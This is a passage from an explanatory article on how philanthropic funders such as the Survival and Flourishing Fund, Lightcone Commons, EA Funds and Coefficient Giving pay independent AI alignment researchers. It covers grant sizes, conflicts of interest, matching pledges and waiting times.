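In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure and another $1,197,000 for four projects Lightcone sponsored: Wentworth's research, Lorell's research, AI Lab Watch and Missing Measures. The two amounts together made up 7.3% of the round. According to *The commons without the tragedy*, a Lightcone Commons page about Lightcone's new funding platform, Lightcone also helped develop the software that SFF and Lightspeed have used to distribute over $100 million. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, helped design speculation grants.

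Lightcone's financial interest in the sponsored projects is probably modest. If it charged the 5% to 10% that Ashgro typically does, the four projects would bring it $60,000 to $120,000, from which it would have to pay to administer them. A shared circle of acquaintances seems a more serious concern. Wentworth and Lorell publish on LessWrong, which Lightcone runs, so the people there know their work far better than the work of researchers who publish elsewhere. SFF does not say who approved each speculation grant, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone connected with Lightcone approved the $330,000 that the two received early. The panel later valued both researchers' work at more than their advances, which is some evidence that the early grants were sound by SFF's own standards.

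Two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bourgon and Soares, were on the Main Track panel while the institute was an applicant. The panel votes on which decisions a member with a conflict of interest must sit out. SFF's announcement does not list recusals, but the panel probably did not let the two men fund their own employer.

The published figures are consistent with Bourgon and Soares recusing themselves. Almost all of the institute's money came from the Freedom Track, and none came from the Synthetic Mean. If they did recuse themselves, the other four Main Track members could still have funded the institute, but they may have seen little need to because the Freedom Track was already giving so much. The figures could also look like this without a recusal, since each grant lowers the value of further money on everyone's curves.

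The Eisenstat Research Program is a less obvious case. The Main Track was its largest source of money, and half of its grant, nearly $300,000, was to pass through the institute as sponsor. Bourgon and Soares may have sat out this decision too, in which case other members supplied the Main Track's $251,000. Or the panel may not have considered sponsorship a close enough tie to require them to sit out.

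None of this shows that anyone broke a rule, but SFF doesn't restrict how much Recommenders talk to one another or to Tallinn outside the meetings, so a recused member's opinion can still reach the people who decide. Outsiders can't check every relationship, because three of the twelve Recommenders chose to remain anonymous. SFF could make such cases easier to judge by publishing the number of recusals for each application without naming anyone.

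### Matching pledges

In 2025, about a quarter of the recommended money was in matching pledges, which totaled $8.83 million across 29 applicants. Tallinn offered the pledges partly to make applicants less dependent on him.

An applicant who accepts a pledge chooses a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. The rate is the number of dollars Tallinn adds for each dollar from other donors. To claim a whole pledge of $P at rate r, the applicant must therefore raise

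P ÷ r.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose a matching rate of 1 for the $1,392,000 pledged to it, which required it to raise the same amount elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 0.25 for a pledge of $696,000, which required almost $2.8 million from other donors. A low rate makes the money harder to claim but can help an applicant in the S-process, because the algorithm gives credit for the outside donations that a pledge requires.

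None of the three named researchers received a pledge, and neither did the Eisenstat Research Program, AI Lab Watch or CORAL. They therefore didn't have to raise more money, but they also missed the boost in the algorithm. An institute with fundraising staff and regular donors can accept a pledge at little risk, since it may already expect enough donations to meet the condition. A theorist working alone would have to take time from research to find donors. If Lorell's remaining $100,000 had been a pledge at a rate of 0.25, he would have had to raise $400,000, far more than his entire recommendation. At a rate of 4 he would have needed only $25,000, but raising so little outside money would probably have meant a smaller boost.

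Live Theory, another small research project, did accept a matching pledge. Of its $128,000 recommendation, $70,000 depended on the project raising an equal amount by the end of 2025.

SFF also tried to attract donors without attaching conditions to Tallinn's money. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond those Tallinn funded for other donors to consider.

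### The 2026 round

The 2025 table is the latest available. SFF expected to announce its main 2026 results in September and the rest by the end of November. It planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* allots $14 million to $28 million of this to the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks, and $6 million to $12 million to three new theme rounds. Even the top of the range for the three tracks is below the 2025 total, but SFF tends to exceed its estimates, so a cut is far from certain.

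The new themes are climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. None covers AI alignment, so alignment theorists still depend on the general panel. The closest theme is human self-enhancement, which includes research on raising human intelligence. SFF presents this research as a way for people to keep pace with AI. An alignment researcher who has moved into that field could apply under this theme.

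A lone researcher would find it hard to apply to several rounds at once, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund allows multiple applications only if each has its own team or responsible person, plan and budget. An institute with several departments can meet this condition much more easily.

Past recipients also have to submit a new application, and SFF warns that earlier support doesn't guarantee more, partly because the Recommenders change from round to round. The Recommenders are required only to skim each application that received a speculation grant. Wentworth, Lorell and Payor could therefore lose their funding because a new panel has different interests or less time, even if their work is going well.

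By default, 2026 grants also require recipients to release all their intellectual property for free use. Written work must be open access, and software must carry permissive licences that let anyone use and modify it. Most alignment theorists already publish their work for free, so this changes little for them. It could be a problem for a researcher who decides that publishing a finding would be dangerous because it would help companies build more powerful AI. SFF allows exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose of the work, and gives the example of components that reveal tampering.

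## How other funders pay individual researchers

Until 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund, which Tallinn had helped to finance in 2021, was an obvious alternative to SFF for researchers who could not find a fiscal sponsor. It has now closed. EA Funds, the arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism that hosted it, said that the fund's managers were stepping back and that a new team would start under a new name because donors had trusted those particular people.

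Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for leaving. Other funders had begun making many small grants, and the managers had work they thought more valuable. Parikh also found that grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics took disproportionate time and created legal risks for the Centre. Over time he had adjusted which grants he would consider to suit what the Centre could handle. In 2019, Habryka had given much the same reason for SFF's refusal to fund individuals at all.

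### Where an individual can apply in late 2026

The fund's managers kept control of about $2.8 million of its remaining money and planned to give out most of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in July 2026. The platform uses a version of the S-process but is open to many donors. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that other donors matched it. The provisional list of other donors came to about $14 million, including $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Lightcone Commons has since made its decisions for that round and is taking applications for later ones.

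Individuals can apply to Lightcone Commons without a sponsor. According to its *Apply for funding*, the staff decide whether a project counts as charitable and, if so, sponsor it themselves. Some donors can also pay for work that does not qualify. The main exception is for applicants in Russia and India, where Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants. When a researcher in India suggested a paid research contract instead of a charitable grant, Habryka agreed to look into it.

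The remaining $900,000 or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund. A full-time team at EA Funds runs it, and both individuals and organisations can apply at any time if their project is at an early stage.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has distributed over a billion dollars of Moskovitz's money. Its *Career development and transition funding* page describes the programme for individuals as open until further notice. The programme pays for study, internships and periods of exploration. Through the newer *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving looks for founders of AI safety initiatives, so the project offers less to someone who wants to keep working alone.

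| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lightcone Commons | EA Funds (Transformative AI Fund) | Coefficient Giving (career funding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person apply without a sponsor? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides? | Recommenders and Tallinn; one Speculator for an early grant | Donors, directly or through evaluators they trust; one grantor for a direct grant | Full-time staff | Staff, sometimes with outside advisers |
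| Typical size | $202,000 to $258,000 for the three people named in 2025 | No set range | $10,000 to $150,000 | No set range |
| Typical length | No set period | No set period | No set period | Three months to a year in its examples, longer for degrees |
| Time to a decision | Six to eight months for a round; often under a month for a speculation grant | Two to five months on the first timetable; faster for direct grants | No target yet | About six weeks |
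| Reporting duties | None to SFF; the paying body may set some | None specified | None specified | Other income and changes in enrolment |
| Are reasons public? | No | If the evaluator chooses | Planned for a selection of grants | Profiles of a few past recipients |

The table leaves out three other funders. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers still work part-time, accepts individuals, according to Granted AI. It also planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, so people who applied there could receive some of that money. Manifund, Chen's platform, gives regrantors their own budgets, and how much a researcher gets and how long it takes depend on which regrantor is interested. The Foresight Institute, a science charity in San Francisco, also accepted individuals, but its latest call closed on 31 October.

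### Waiting times, feedback and follow-up

SFF is the slowest of these funders for applicants who have to wait for the full round. Most people who request a speculation grant hear within a month, but SFF sets no deadline for a reply, and those it turns down may not hear until after the round's deadline for speculation grants has passed. SFF encourages rejected applicants to try again but gives them no feedback, so they cannot tell whether the Speculators found the work weak or never read about it.

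Because SFF does not follow its grantees' work, a theorist working on a problem that may take years doesn't have to produce a paper every quarter. But later panels also have no record of results, so recommenders have to judge past work from the new application, their own reading and what colleagues tell them.

Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks, can sometimes decide urgent cases sooner, and plans to reply to every applicant. Its main condition is that recipients must report any other income they receive during the grant, and it may then reduce the amount or shorten the period. Someone who later won an SFF grant could therefore lose part of their Coefficient Giving grant.

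The wait at Lightcone Commons is less certain because the platform has completed only one round. Applications for that round closed two months before the planned announcement, and rounds were to follow every three months. One reader calculated that applicants would wait between two and five months. Habryka replied that the early deadline applied only to the first round and that later waits would average about two months. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average to two or three weeks.

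The Transformative AI Fund has made no such forecast. In its launch announcement, EA Funds declined to publish response times until it was confident in them, and warned that the first months would be slow. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its grants and explain representative decisions. The first should appear before the end of 2026. Until then, outsiders have little evidence for judging the fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can cannot apply its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to a successor with a different team and scope.

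### How far the sizes can be compared

Over nine years the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of at most $42,700. The 18 grants in its July 2021 report averaged about $55,000. SFF's recommendations for Wentworth, Lorell and Payor in 2025 averaged $230,000, more than five times the Long-Term Future Fund's nine-year average.

Most of that gap probably comes from what the grants were for. The fund's average includes small grants for training and for organisations' first projects, while SFF's figure covers three established researchers picked by a panel. The grants may also cover different periods. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund arranged $50,000 for six months of Wentworth's work, or $100,000 a year. SFF's $258,000 for him has no published period. If it was meant to last two years, it came to $129,000 a year, a modest rise over four years.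 If it was meant to last one year, his funding had more than doubled.

Each funder's budget also matters. The Transformative AI Fund began with about $1 million, enough for 20 grants of $50,000 or four on SFF's scale of about $250,000. It hopes to raise much more.

### Which arrangement suits which researcher

Coefficient Giving's programme best suits newcomers who need a few months' salary. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, a short budget and a CV. One of the programme's examples is a recent physics PhD graduate who wants six months to study machine learning and try interpretability projects. Bryce Cai, a past recipient, received three to six months of funding to move into technical safety work. During the grant he took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which then hired him full-time. He estimated that the move would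 have taken several months longer without the money.

The other three recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles also went on to institutions or further study. Coefficient Giving presumably chose these cases because they went well, so they show what it counts as success, though not how often its grants succeed. Someone who intends to remain independent would be asking it to pay for a different kind of career. Its closest example is a professor who takes a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety and presumably has a post to return to.

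An established researcher who needs a year or more has better prospects at SFF or Lightcone Commons. At SFF, the researcher must first find a sponsor and then get a speculation grant from a Speculator. Lightcone Commons removed both requirements, but its staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators start reading. Evaluators do not have to read every application, so a poor rating could have some of the same effect as failing to get a speculation grant.

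Lightcone Commons could also suit a project that one expert believes in but a committee would reject. As at SFF, donors choose which evaluators to trust, and no evaluator can veto another's choice. When two evaluators want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the money each directs.

Suppose evaluator A directs $2 million and wants a researcher to have $90,000, while evaluator B directs $1 million and would stop at $60,000. They split the first $60,000 two to one, so A pays $40,000 and B pays $20,000. A then pays the last $30,000 alone. The researcher receives $90,000, the same amount A would have provided without B. B's support leaves A another $20,000 to spend elsewhere, but only an evaluator who wanted to go above $90,000 could raise the grant.

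A researcher who cannot wait for a Lightcone Commons round may get money from a direct grantor, someone who has a budget from a donor for immediate grants. If a grantor pays $10,000 and the next round supports the project, the first $10,000 of that support goes back into the grantor's budget. This system closely resembles SFF's speculation grants. Lightcone Commons kept the programme small in its first round, but aims eventually to give most successful applicants part of their money within one or two weeks.

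Researchers who apply to several funders may not get independent judgements. Habryka, Parikh, Mowshowitz, Soares and Yudkowsky were confirmed as evaluators for the first round, and each already had a role at SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund or both. One reader commenting on the closure announcement pointed out that waiving Lightcone's fees on the fund's money did not remove the more important conflict of interest, because in so small a field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. A grantmaker on the platform says in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* that they prefer people whose good work they have already seen. This is a sensible way to judge researchers with no institution behind them, but it gives little chance to those the grantmaker doesn't know.

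### The case for and against funding individuals

The most common objection to funding individual researchers is that checking one person's research can take as long as checking an institute's, for a far smaller grant. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that dozens of philanthropists want to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but depend on very few advisers to find and vet projects.

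Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported that Recommenders in SFF's latest round faced more than 200 applications even after the first filter, and that SFF expected each Recommender to spend about 30 hours. Divided equally, that would allow nine minutes per application and leave no time for meetings. Mathematical research programmes are especially hard to judge that quickly. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time.

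Lightcone Commons lets evaluators specialise and pays them 2% of the money they direct. This gives them less incentive to evaluate small grants, since they earn $1,000 for directing $50,000 to a researcher and $20,000 for directing $1 million to an institute. Habryka argues that many of the most effective grants are small, so a funder who avoids them to save time will miss some of the best opportunities.

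Parikh doubts that evaluators' time is the main constraint. He thinks the field needs people who notice important ideas that others have overlooked, and that full-time grantmakers rarely develop the knowledge to back unfashionable ones. The Long-Term Future Fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their time on research or on running organisations. EA Funds has chosen full-time staff for the fund's successor, expecting them to be quicker and more reliable. That approach may well suit newcomers who need a quick answer, but Parikh's seems better for theoretical alignment work, where few people can follow the arguments.

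EA Funds also argues for preferring organisations, because fellowships and courses already train many people but there are too few organisations to employ them or to absorb the money that may soon arrive. It still funds individuals because many organisations begin with one person and a small grant, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. This reasoning supports funding a future founder much more than it supports funding a mathematician who doesn't want to hire anyone.

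Working alone can also leave a researcher without guidance. Gleave's concern about Collman, who had little finished work after several years of grants, shows why this might worry a funder. The Foresight Institute tried to reduce isolation by offering desks and computing power along with grants in San Francisco and Berlin. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gave strong priority to people who would work there in person, and considered requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. This brings researchers into contact with their peers but excludes most of those who cannot travel. EA Funds suggests that a funder that has seen many similar projects can help from a distance by making introductions and warning of common mistakes, though this is much less support than a colleague who reads the proofs can give.

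One argument for funding individuals is that they might attempt work that institutions avoid. The AI safety researcher Dan Braun (2026) wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research, and praised people who had taken risks on ideas that failed, but he did not name any projects. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he could not assess the claim without examples. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had attempted its work, but thought that research into the inner workings of AI models had probably harmed the field by drawing people away from better projects. Ambition alone is therefore a weak reason for a grant, and someone still has to judge the particular idea.

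Another attraction of grants is that researchers can criticise an AI laboratory, or pursue work with no commercial use, without risking a job there. But the donors' wealth may depend on the same companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz both had much of their money tied to AI, and asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading laboratories lost 80% of their value. Safety funding may become more dependent on these companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next large increase in funding to their stock market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public.

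This doesn't mean that donors tell researchers what to conclude, and they have little opportunity to do so through SFF, which leaves grantees alone. The greater danger is that many grants could shrink at once. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. But independent researchers would still lose their income in such a crash, and they would have no employer to pay them while they looked for another donor.
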